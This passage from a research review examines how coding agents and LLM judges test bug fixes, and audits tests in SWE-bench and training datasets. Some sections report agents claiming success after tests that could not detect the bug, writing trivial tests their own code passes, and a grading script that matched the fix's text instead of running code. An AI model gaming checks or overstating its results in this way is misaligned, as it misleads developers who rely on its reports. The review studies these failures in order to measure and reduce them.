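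Without a reference solution, ARBITER can still propose an input, and a machine can confirm that the program crashes or runs too long on it. The machine can't confirm that an answer is wrong, and wrong answers made up between 65% and 77% of ARBITER's successful counterexamples, depending on the set of programs. In contests, a slow but simple program can often take the place of the reference solution. For one Olympiad problem, ARBITER wrote such a program and compared its answers with those of the program being tested on 100,000 random inputs. For software that applies a company's refund rules, there is no simple version to compare against unless someone has written the rules down.

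*ZeroCoder* (2026) describes training without trusted evidence. One model writes both programs and tests, and a selection method like those in the previous section uses the test results to choose among the programs. The model is rewarded for tests that agree with the chosen programs and, increasingly as training goes on, for tests that catch subtly faulty programs. If most of the programs and tests share a misreading of the problem, the model is rewarded for that misreading. This would spoil only one answer if the method were used just for selection, but training on it would make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

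## Agents testing their own bug fixes

Developers often encounter generated tests when a coding agent fixes a bug in a program. The agent reads the bug report, finds the relevant code and edits it. It usually also writes tests, and when they pass, it reports that the bug is fixed. It has no reference solution or official tests to check against, so the same model interprets the report, writes the fix and decides what to test.

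An agent can use its tests to learn what the code does and where an attempted fix fails. The developer can also use them as evidence when deciding whether to accept the fix. Tests that are useful for one purpose may be poor for the other.

As evidence, passing tests are fairly weak. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at coding requests by five models. The agents had run tests in 99.7% of them, and in 61.3% the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. Suppose that an agent solves 70% of its tasks (an invented figure) and that every successful attempt also ends with passing tests and a claim of success. The probability that an attempt ending this way has succeeded is then

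$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.613} \approx 0.79.$$

The passing tests would raise a developer's confidence only from 70% to 79%.

### Tests in successful and failed runs

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) examines how agents test their fixes and whether the testing makes a difference. It analyses 3,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark grades each fix with human-written tests, which reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones. The agents worked from a command line, with a prompt that recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the model.

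| Model | Issues solved | Successful runs with new test files | Failed runs with new test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

Whether a run contains tests is a poor predictor of whether it succeeded. How often agents write tests varies far more between models than between a model's successful and failed runs. GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file and solved almost as many issues as the best model, while MiniMax M2 nearly always wrote one and came fifth. The study counts only new test files, so GPT-5.2 may still have tested its work with existing tests or one-off commands.

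Agents also ran their test files more often on issues they failed to fix (6.5 times per issue) than on issues they fixed (4.8). Harder bugs presumably take more attempts, so this doesn't mean testing did harm.

Many of the test files checked very little. Excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few to compare, they contained about 44,000 print statements and only 8,800 assertions. The agent can learn from a printed value, for example that a function returned an empty list. But a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so a file that only prints values passes unless it crashes. A developer who sees only that it passed learns almost nothing about the fix. Depending on the model, 52–60% of the assertions required an exact value, so these were only as reliable as the agent's understanding of the issue.

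### Asking for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues then reran four of the models on the same 500 issues, for another 2,000 runs. They told two models to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none. The third column below gives the share of issues on which the model started or stopped writing test files as instructed.

| Model | Instruction | Changed as instructed | Issues solved | Input tokens |
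|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in the number of issues solved is statistically significant, but the differences in token use are large. Kimi used about half as many input tokens when it wrote no tests.

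GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues under both prompts, but it newly solved 27 and no longer solved 27 others. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. Gemini's result changed on 6% of the 305 issues where it wrote tests under both prompts, compared with 10% of the issues where it started writing tests.

New tests may still be useful despite these results. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved slightly fewer issues without them, and the confidence intervals allow for a real loss of about six percentage points for each model. The models ran only once under each prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent software. The agents could also still run a project's existing tests, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of stopping testing altogether.

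More tests didn't help in a different task either. In *agentic testing*, Dan Luu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for the Zstd compression format from scratch and graded it with hidden tests. Luu compared 26 prompts and four longer sets of instructions, with 160 runs of each. Agents told to use test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code, wrote about twice as many tests as agents with no testing instructions, but fewer of their programs were fully correct. Asking for tests in Rust's standard test framework also produced more tests but no improvement.

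The additional tests often missed the parts of the program where bugs were likely. For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up their order would pass. Other agents used data that was the same forwards and backwards to test whether the program read bits in the right direction.

The highest score went to Luu's own instructions, which told agents to list likely mistakes and choose inputs that would expose them. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking, but what the agents chose to test seems to have mattered more than how many tests they wrote. Luu isn't sceptical of testing in general. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a process with heavy testing and no code review that produced better software than any review-based process Luu knew of.

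### Running the tests on the buggy code

A passing test is evidence that a bug is gone only if the test would have failed while the bug was there. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often agents' tests meet this condition. They followed up on a finding in *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) that commercial agents' failed fixes had often passed the agents' own checks.

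Xu and Wu gave GPT-5.6 Sol 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from a collection of more recent issues. They recorded every check that the agent ran after it first edited the program. They separated the test files from the agent's other edits so they could rerun each check on the original buggy code, the agent's version and the reference fix.

An invented bug report can illustrate the possible results. It says that a leap-year function wrongly returns `True` for 1900. The agent applies the rule about centuries only from 1900 onwards and forgets the exception for years divisible by 400:

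```python
# buggy code
return year % 4 == 0

# agent's fix
return year % 4 == 0 and (year < 1900 or year % 100 != 0)
```

The reference fix implements the complete rule. The agent's function passes all four tests in the table but is still wrong for 1800 and 2000. The last column shows how common each pattern was among the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare.

| Test expects | Buggy code | Agent's fix | Reference fix | What the pass means | Share |
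|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `False` for 1900 | fail | pass | pass | the reported bug is gone | 39.5% |
| `False` for 2000 | fail | pass | fail | the behaviour changed, but the reference fix disagrees | 14.5% |
| `True` for 2024 | pass | pass | pass | something that worked still works | 44.8% |
| `True` for 1800 | pass | pass | fail | the agent's fix keeps behaviour that the reference fix changes | 1.2% |

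Overall, 54% of the passing checks would have failed on the buggy code. The other 46% would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing. Some of these were existing project tests that the agent chose to run, which can reveal that a fix has broken something else. But in 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix when every check it had passed would also have passed on the buggy code, so the checks gave no evidence that the bug was fixed.

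Of the checks that failed on the buggy code, 27% also failed on the reference fix. Some may enforce a mistake, as the test for 2000 does, and others may enforce a harmless choice the agent made, such as the wording of an error message. Either kind of check would reject a correct fix if someone used it to grade other attempts.

Developers can do part of this analysis themselves, because they always have the buggy code. If they run the agent's new tests on it and nothing fails, the tests don't detect the bug. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards is better evidence, but developers still need a reference fix or a careful reading of the bug report to distinguish a test like the one for 1900 from one like the test for 2000.

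### Better evidence without better fixes

Xu and Wu also tried giving the agent feedback whenever one of its checks passed. In some runs, the feedback was a general reminder that a passing check might not cover the reported problem. In others, it showed whether the check also passed on the buggy code.

| Feedback | Runs with passing checks, none of which detect the bug | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
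| None | 23.8% | 65.9% |
| General reminder | 21.4% | 66.0% |
| Result on the buggy code | 13.6% | 66.8% |

Telling the agent about the buggy code led to more informative tests, but the share of issues it solved barely changed. The difference between the last two rows is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5. One possible explanation is that the agent often fixed the bug correctly before it had a test that could show this. Even so, the better tests would help a developer decide which fixes to trust.

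Information about the checks helped predict which fixes would pass the official tests. Without it, a statistical model ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 52% of the time, little better than chance. Adding it raised this to 69%. The model could help decide which fixes need a closer look, but it is far too inaccurate to replace the official tests.

How often agents lack useful evidence for their fixes depends on the model and the setup. On a subset of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra ended 40.5% of its ordinary runs with passing checks that couldn't detect the bug, compared with 18.9% for Sol. When the software required Sol to plan its work and verify the result before submitting, its rate fell to 8.3%. The samples are small, but requiring a verification step takes little extra work and needs no trusted answer.

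### Refining tests over several rounds

An agent can also try to improve its tests by working out why they disagree with its fix. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first expands the bug report into a detailed requirement, with steps to reproduce the problem and criteria for success. The system then writes a fix and ten test scripts. If the fix passes all ten, the system accepts it. Otherwise, an agent looks for contradictions, omissions and ambiguities in the requirement, and the system revises the requirement and the tests. In the main experiments, this could go on for up to four rounds.

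Each script contains tests that reproduce the bug and tests that check whether other behaviour still works. Kuang and colleagues count a script as correct if the tests for the bug fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference fix, and the other tests always pass. They measured this with two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, on 100 issues from each of three benchmarks.

With a single prompt, an average of 13% of the scripts were correct. REAgent's first round produced 22%, and the next three raised this to 32%, 38% and 44%, so more than half were still wrong at the end. The final figure ranged from 30.5% to 56.1%, depending on the model and benchmark. Both models are fairly old, and current ones would probably write correct tests more often. REAgent had no access to the reference fix, so it could detect only misreadings that caused some disagreement between the requirement, the fix and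 the tests.

These mostly wrong tests still seem to have helped the agent. REAgent solved 29% of the issues on average, compared with 22% for a version in which an LLM judge rated the requirement instead of running tests on a fix. When a fix doesn't pass every script, REAgent keeps the requirement whose fix passed the most. The ACES results showed that this kind of ranking can work even with many bad tests. However, the version with the judge produced many more patches that couldn't be applied to the code. Even a poor test can catch that kind of failure, which may explain some of the difference.

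### A judge with the official tests at hand

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can repair poor tests much more reliably because it has the official tests. In the benchmark's main task, an agent has to set up a project, fix an issue and write tests for the fix. The judge, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5, reads the results and runs the code.

To check the new tests, the judge removes the fix and sees whether they fail for the right reason. A test gets a lower score if it fails only because it tries to import a function the fix introduced, since it would fail on the old code whatever the bug was. If the tests are poor, the judge uses the official tests to refine them, then runs the improved tests on the agent's fix.

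One task was to make the forum software NodeBB delete users' old profile images. The agent's fix deleted only the current image, and its tests didn't check what happened when a user closed an account. The judge wrote a test for that case and found three leftover files. But it tested that case partly because it had already read the reference fix, which deletes all of a user's accumulated images.

Guan and colleagues measured how much the judge relies on the reference fix by having it assess the same work without one. The average score it gave the agents' code rose from 64.3% to 82.7%, almost entirely because it missed faults when reading the code. In a separate task that involved only writing the fix, its false accept rate rose from 8.7% to 14.3%, measured against the official tests. False rejects stayed below 1% with or without the reference fix.

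The benchmark also shows how using an agent's own tests can distort its score. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 only had to write the fix, the judge ran the official tests, and the code scored 57%. In the full task, the code scored 90%. Guan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent running and correcting its code as it works. But in the full task, the judge uses the agent's own tests whenever it rates them good enough, and it gives partial credit when only some pass, so the score could rise without the code being any better. The score based on reading the code fell from 68% to 61%.

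Agents also wrote worse tests in the full task than in the separate test-writing task. Guan and colleagues say this is because agents write trivial tests that their own code will pass. Another likely reason is that in the separate task, the agents could see the official fix and learn the correct behaviour from it.

Yet removing the test-writing step from SWE-Cycle's full task lowered the scores for the setup and the code. Chen and colleagues may have found smaller effects because agents in SWE-bench Verified start with a working installation. In SWE-Cycle they have to build one, and writing tests may push them to get the program running. The tests can be valuable for that reason even if passing them is weak evidence that the bug is fixed.

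## LLM judges compared with human reviewers: audits of SWE-bench

Guan and colleagues measured their judge's errors against official tests, which can also be wrong. This section covers tests that people wrote for real changes to open-source software. Engineers have reviewed many of these tests and recorded which ones are faulty, so researchers can compare an LLM judge's verdicts with the engineers' labels.

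Developers wrote each SWE-bench task's tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the tasks with this problem. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Engineers review the hardest tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of these tasks had a material flaw in the tests or the description.

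The most common flaw (35.5% of the tasks) was a test that enforces details of the implementation. One issue asks pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to take type hints into account. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions that name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test checks what the patch does.

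In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, but the total could be higher because the engineers didn't review the rest.

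Some of the other tasks may have invalid tests that models pass anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is fair.

### Agents and engineers on the same 286 tasks

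OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. The audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, compares agents with people more directly.

An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task. They could run the tests, study failed attempts and read the repository, where nearby code often settles details the instructions leave open. The agents made several independent passes, after which a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis.

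The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). When the agents assigned a task to a category of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

The agents and engineers differed most on weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The agents found weak tests in 4.1% of the tasks (roughly 30) and the engineers in 9.4% (roughly 69). A likely reason is that failed attempts help reveal tests that are too strict but not weak ones, as in the E2E-SWE review. The first filter also relied partly on records of failures, so it may have missed many weak tests before either group's review.

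Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The two verdicts also aren't fully independent, because a person made the final decision in the agents' review and the engineers eventually saw the automated analysis.

When Dan and colleagues revised the same benchmark, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks that agents had flagged in the two later audits. More than half of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. For instructions that left out something the tests require, missed problems were more common than false flags. The team repaired 119 of these instructions, 25 because of flags that the engineers had confirmed and 94 because of a final review of the whole benchmark. Most of the repairs were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, so the agents may have treated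 the missing details as guessable.

### Labels that people disagree on

Expert labels are an imperfect standard because experts often disagree. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among the engineers who had labelled tasks for SWE-bench Verified, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.41 on whether the tests were adequate, below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before they rely on labels. Oliva and colleagues then spent seven weeks and about 882 hours labelling 840 tasks from another dataset, and their weekly agreement on tests ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.39.

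SPICE is an automated alternative to human annotation in which a model labels each task three times and the majority label is used. On 110 tasks, the best versions matched the human annotators' majority label 87.3% of the time on whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% on whether the tests were adequate. In a smaller check of 48 tasks, reviewers agreed with 60% of SPICE's verdicts on tests. It was often too strict and rejected simple but valid tests.

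When the reviewers disagreed with a SPICE verdict on tests, its three explanations agreed with each other no better than chance, so low agreement could help flag verdicts that reviewers would dispute. Labelling 1,000 tasks with SPICE cost about $5, compared with an estimated $100,000 for engineers to do it.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, using only tasks on which all the human annotators had agreed. The Python test set had 56 tasks with inadequate tests and 109 with adequate ones. The counts below are derived from the published scores for judges running GPT-5.6 Luna.

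| Judge | Inadequate tests found (of 56) | Adequate tests wrongly flagged (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 5 |
| Codex | 17 | 5 |
| SPICE | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 52 | 23 |

Claude Code and Codex missed most of the inadequate tests, even though they could explore the whole repository. They seem to have lacked clear criteria for what counts as a fault, not information about the code.

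ExLabel, the study's own system, learns this from examples. It works through tasks that people have already labelled, compares its verdicts with theirs, and writes down a lesson from each. For a new task, it retrieves the three most relevant lessons. In one task, the issue is a request to mark a feature of Django, a web framework, as outdated, and the test requires the exact wording of the warning. The model accepted this test when it had no lessons, but rejected it after reading one about details that the task doesn't specify.

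The researchers removed tasks that annotators had labelled adequate if the tests required an exact error message that the task never stated, so the labels favour judges that look for this fault. ExLabel also did much worse on seven other programming languages, where it found 37 of 62 inadequate test suites and wrongly flagged 86 of 286 adequate ones.

### A narrower question for two judges

A test can be inadequate because it is too strict or too weak. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examine only tests that are too strict. They ask the judge to imagine competent developers who know the repository and have read the task, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. Assuming each developer writes a correct fix, the judge must answer, "Would every such fix pass the evaluation tests?"

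The judge answers on a four-point scale. The invented examples below assume an issue about a leap-year function that returns `True` for 1900 and crashes on text input when it should give a clear error.

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | what the task directly describes | the function returns `False` for 1900 |
| 2 | what a careful reader would infer | the function also returns `False` for 2100 |
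| 3 | one of several valid choices | the error message has one exact wording |
| 4 | how the developer wrote the fix | a private function called `_is_century` exists |

Aggarwal and Hu call a task overspecified if it scores 3 or 4, which means the tests reject at least one reasonable fix. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix passes.

The judge sees the task description and the tests, but not the repository or the reference fix. In a trial, showing it the reference fix made no measurable difference to accuracy. The judge has to list each requirement the tests impose and decide whether the description states it, convention settles it, or it remains open. For each open requirement, the judge must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why there is none.

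Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each score every task. To reduce false alarms, the final score is the lower of the two, so a task is flagged only if both models score it 3 or 4.

To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks known to be either overspecified or fine. They took the overspecified tasks from two earlier human reviews. They counted a task as fine if all three of OpenAI's original annotators had approved the tests and at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved it with sufficiently different patches. They developed the prompt on 138 tasks and then ran it once on another 206.

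| Judge | Overspecified tasks flagged (of 112) | Fine tasks flagged (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |
| Claude alone | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |
| GPT alone | 105 (94%) | 17 (18%) |

Claude alone had the same accuracy as the pair in this case. The agreement rule is still a sensible precaution, because without labelled tasks a developer wouldn't know which of the two models raises more false alarms.

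Even the four wrong flags are debatable, because each identifies a real choice that the description leaves open, such as the order of a list. Most agents make the choice that passes the tests, perhaps because it is the natural one or because they have memorized the original fix.

These tasks are all clear cases, which is the main limitation. On the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified (117 tasks) and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. If the measured error rates held on Verified, about 16 of its 117 flags would be wrong. The real number is probably higher, because the two judges agreed less on the full benchmark (Cohen's kappa of 0.61, versus 0.82 on the held-out tasks).

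Wang, Xu and He (2026) had people read the same 500 tasks for *PAIChecker*. They found mismatches between the issue and the change that developers merged in 13.6% of the tasks, and in 14 of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved. Much of the difference from Aggarwal and Hu's 23% comes from the definitions. *PAIChecker* counts an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer asked for more information or a later discussion changed the request, whereas Aggarwal and Hu's judges flag any choice that a reasonable developer could make differently.

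Careful human readers also seem to miss some of these faults, so definitions don't explain everything. Wang, Xu and He had a category for tests that require exact text missing from the issue, and they put only one task in it. At least one other task seems to belong there. Its issue says that a date field shouldn't crash when someone enters a huge year, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.

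### Loosening the tests

The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. This gap is consistent with the flagged tests rejecting correct patches, but the flagged tasks could also be harder.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the flags by running code. They took 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the fix but hadn't broken anything else, from 108 of the flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then relaxed the tests. It saw the task, the reference fix and the judges' findings, but none of the failed patches. Its instructions were to loosen only what the description leaves open, and to decline if it thought the judges were wrong. A relaxed version counted only if it met three conditions:

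- At least one test for the fix still failed on the buggy code.
- The reference fix passed.
- Patches that had passed the original tests still passed.

The model produced an acceptable version for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 rejected patches, 61% now passed.

Any looser test will let more patches through, so as a control the researchers took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and made the model loosen one requirement in each. Of 417 rejected patches for these tasks, 29% then passed. Patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the gap between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 50 percentage points. Five tasks accounted for most of the control passes, and only 8% of patches passed on the other 74.

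When the model relaxing the tests was free to decline and didn't see the judges' findings, it left the tests unchanged on all 79 unflagged tasks, while 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. This is weaker confirmation of the judges' findings than it appears, because the model was also one of the two judges and was partly repeating its own verdict.

A patch that passes a relaxed test isn't necessarily correct. The leap-year fix from the previous section correctly returns `False` for 1900 but wrongly returns `False` for 2000 as well. If the bug report mentions only 1900, a model might delete the test for 2000 because it seems to go beyond the report, and the wrong fix would then pass. All three conditions would still hold, because the buggy code fails the test for 1900, the reference fix passes, and removing a test can't make an accepted patch fail.

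Aggarwal and Hu found something similar in the control when they inspected a few of the newly accepted patches from each of the five tasks with the most passes. In four of the tasks, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered.

On flagged tasks, the relaxed tests can also be too loose. One issue asks the code checker pylint to store its data according to a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 agents passed it. All 30 passed the relaxed test, including one whose patch uses the location named in the issue. But the relaxed test accepts almost any absolute path that mentions pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't support.

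The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of these patches that the original tests wrongly rejected. If all of them were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks. Better evidence would come from having engineers review a random sample of the accepted patches and from running the relaxed tests on patches known to be wrong.

### Finding the right fault

A judge can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. In the pyreverse task, it might flag the issue's failure to specify the diagram format but miss the import of `get_annotation`. Most accuracy figures would count this as a success, but anyone who fixed only the problem the judge flagged would leave the real fault in place.

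*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) introduced Task Verification Bench, which tests LLM judges on faults that the makers of coding benchmarks acknowledged when they released corrected versions. The judge gets the original task and must identify the fault the makers later fixed. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a detection overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. Under the stricter count, GPT-5.4 running in Codex found 35–60% of the faults, depending on the benchmark.

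Running code didn't always help the judge. When GPT-5.4 could use the benchmark's testing software, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code.

The 89% recall of Aggarwal and Hu's judges counts a flag even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, so their rate of correct diagnoses could be lower. In the relaxation experiment, showing the judges' findings to the model that relaxed the tests raised the share of patches that passed from 49% to 61%, which offers some reassurance about the diagnoses.

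Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) also checked their auditing agent's diagnoses in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed without seeing the audit, the agent had described 14 correctly and another three in part. On SWE-bench Verified, it had independently reported both of the faulty tasks that OpenAI used as examples, one from pyreverse and one from SymPy. Reviewers confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 serious faults that it reported there.

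For that audit, the agent could read records of earlier attempts. In audits where the agent had only the task files, reviewers confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 serious faults it reported across 12 benchmarks. On the benchmarks it audited both ways, the agent found on average only about half of the serious problems from the files alone that it reported with the records.

A judge can also support its diagnosis by writing a different fix and showing that the tests reject it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires this in an audit of training tasks, but a model still has to decide whether the fix is reasonable.

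## Judging the tests that train coding agents: Qwen's filter and SWE-Gym-Verified

A faulty test in training data changes the model itself, rather than just distorting its score as it would in a benchmark. Training collections are also far larger than benchmarks, so engineers can't review every task. People wrote most of the original tests discussed in this section for real changes to open-source software. Agents set up the projects, write some tests of their own, and judge whether the tests are fair.

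### From a pull request to a reward

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team turns pull requests into training tasks. The team started with 33.3 million pull requests from GitHub and kept about a million that included tests, most of them linked to an issue. A language model splits each change into a fix and its tests. The issue becomes the instruction and the fix the reference solution.

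A building agent then installs the project and writes a script that passes or fails a patch, and the result serves as the reward. The script runs the developers' tests if they are easy to run. Otherwise, the agent writes new ones. For example, the script for a login bug in a JavaScript project runs existing tests, while the script for a bug in a Python font library runs tests that the agent wrote.

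The agent can switch the project between its buggy and fixed versions. The script must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one, and if it doesn't, the agent tries again. These retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a separate set of pull requests.

A script can meet this condition without running the program. One agent's script searched a Scala project's source code for the text of the fix, so it would pass a broken patch containing that text and fail a correct patch without it. Another model inspects each script for such shortcuts. When Claude Opus 4.5 built 320 test cases, 85% of its scripts distinguished the two versions, but only 78% also passed this inspection. The full process produced 807,693 tasks.

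### What two programs can't show

The before-and-after check runs the tests on only two programs, the original code and the reference fix. It shows that at least one patch can pass the tests and earn the reward, but not that every correct patch would pass or that every wrong patch would fail.

One training task comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise a specific error, but nothing happens. The test fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix, as required. But it also checks for the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource", which the issue doesn't include. A patch that raises the right error with a different message gets a reward of 0.

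In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault in a task for the image library Pillow. The issue reports that inverting a black-and-white image causes an error. The only test that determines the reward calls the inversion function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

### Qwen's quality judge

Chen and colleagues used a judge agent to rate the quality of their tasks, and it agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, June 2026) reports a more detailed evaluation. Its judge gets the instruction, the test script and a working copy of the project, where it can read files and run commands. It rates how clear the instruction is and whether the tests match the instruction or are stricter or more lenient than it.

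People had labelled a set of tasks for comparison. One task's instruction was only "do-while loop", but its tests also covered an unrelated operator. Another task's instruction referred to comments in a private Slack channel. A third task's test required the program to reproduce a typo.

The table shows the judge's F1 scores. Each verdict is a majority vote over several runs of the judge.

| Judge | Instruction is clear | Tests match the instruction |
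|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, three votes | 94.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-Max, five votes | 93.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples | 92.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples and the reference fix | 90.8% | 81.2% |

Judging the match is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests check. Two more votes raised the score for judging the match by 3.4 points, and showing the reference fix raised it by 2.5. Both changes slightly lowered the score for judging clarity.

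These differences amount to very few tasks. The published percentages fit a benchmark with 47 tasks whose tests match the instruction. With the reference fix, the judge would have approved 41 of these, along with 13 tasks whose tests don't match. Without it, the judge would have approved 37 and 10. The judge therefore seems more likely to approve tests, whether or not they match the instruction, when it is shown the intended solution. Ding and colleagues hid the repository from one of their reviewers to avoid this effect.

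The Qwen team then trained an internal model on the tasks that passed the filter. It scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than with unfiltered training, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The results appear only as training curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Based on the small benchmark, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approves could still have mismatched tests, so a filter doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful.

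### An audit that has to run the alternative

The Qwen judge can run code, but it doesn't have to prove that a test rejects a correct fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026) requires such proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python tasks introduced in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). The audit uses Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the same models as Aggarwal and Hu's judges.

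Both models examine every assertion in the tests that the fix is supposed to make pass. They are given the issue, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often other models have solved the task. If either model flags an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, each model's agent writes an alternative fix, which must follow the issue but differ from the reference fix in the flagged detail.

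The agents then run the tests. The task gets a false-reject verdict only if one of these fixes fails a suspected assertion and the model that wrote the fix rates it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models' ratings differ or are uncertain, each model reviews the other's fix and they debate the case. This step was used for 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

Of the 2,001 tasks the models judged, 1,091 (55%) got a false-reject verdict. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts. In 810 cases, their separately written fixes failed the same test.

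The two models sometimes disagreed about what counts as a reasonable reading of an issue. For example, one issue reports that a function mishandles a certain kind of array and illustrates the cause with a plain integer. The test also calls the function on an integer. One model argued that the issue covers only arrays, and the other that a fix must address the underlying cause, a disagreement that running tests cannot settle.

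Two of the researchers checked 105 items by hand without knowing the models' verdicts. Both concluded that 33 of 45 flagged assertions required behaviour that the issue and the code didn't specify. Of 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher reached the same conclusion about three and the other about one. The flags were least reliable on tasks that a model could sometimes solve, where the researchers agreed with 25 of 37 flags. The sample is small and the checkers weren't independent of the study, but the audit is clearly better than chance at separating good assertions from bad ones.

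Where possible, the models repair a task by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and 184 repaired tasks passed all the checks. In the Moto task, adding one sentence that gave the error message raised a model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Repaired tasks gained an average of 2.1 successes per eight attempts, while unchanged tasks showed no gain when measured again. Some of the improvement may come from repairs that give extra help with the solution, since one had to name the function where the fix belonged.

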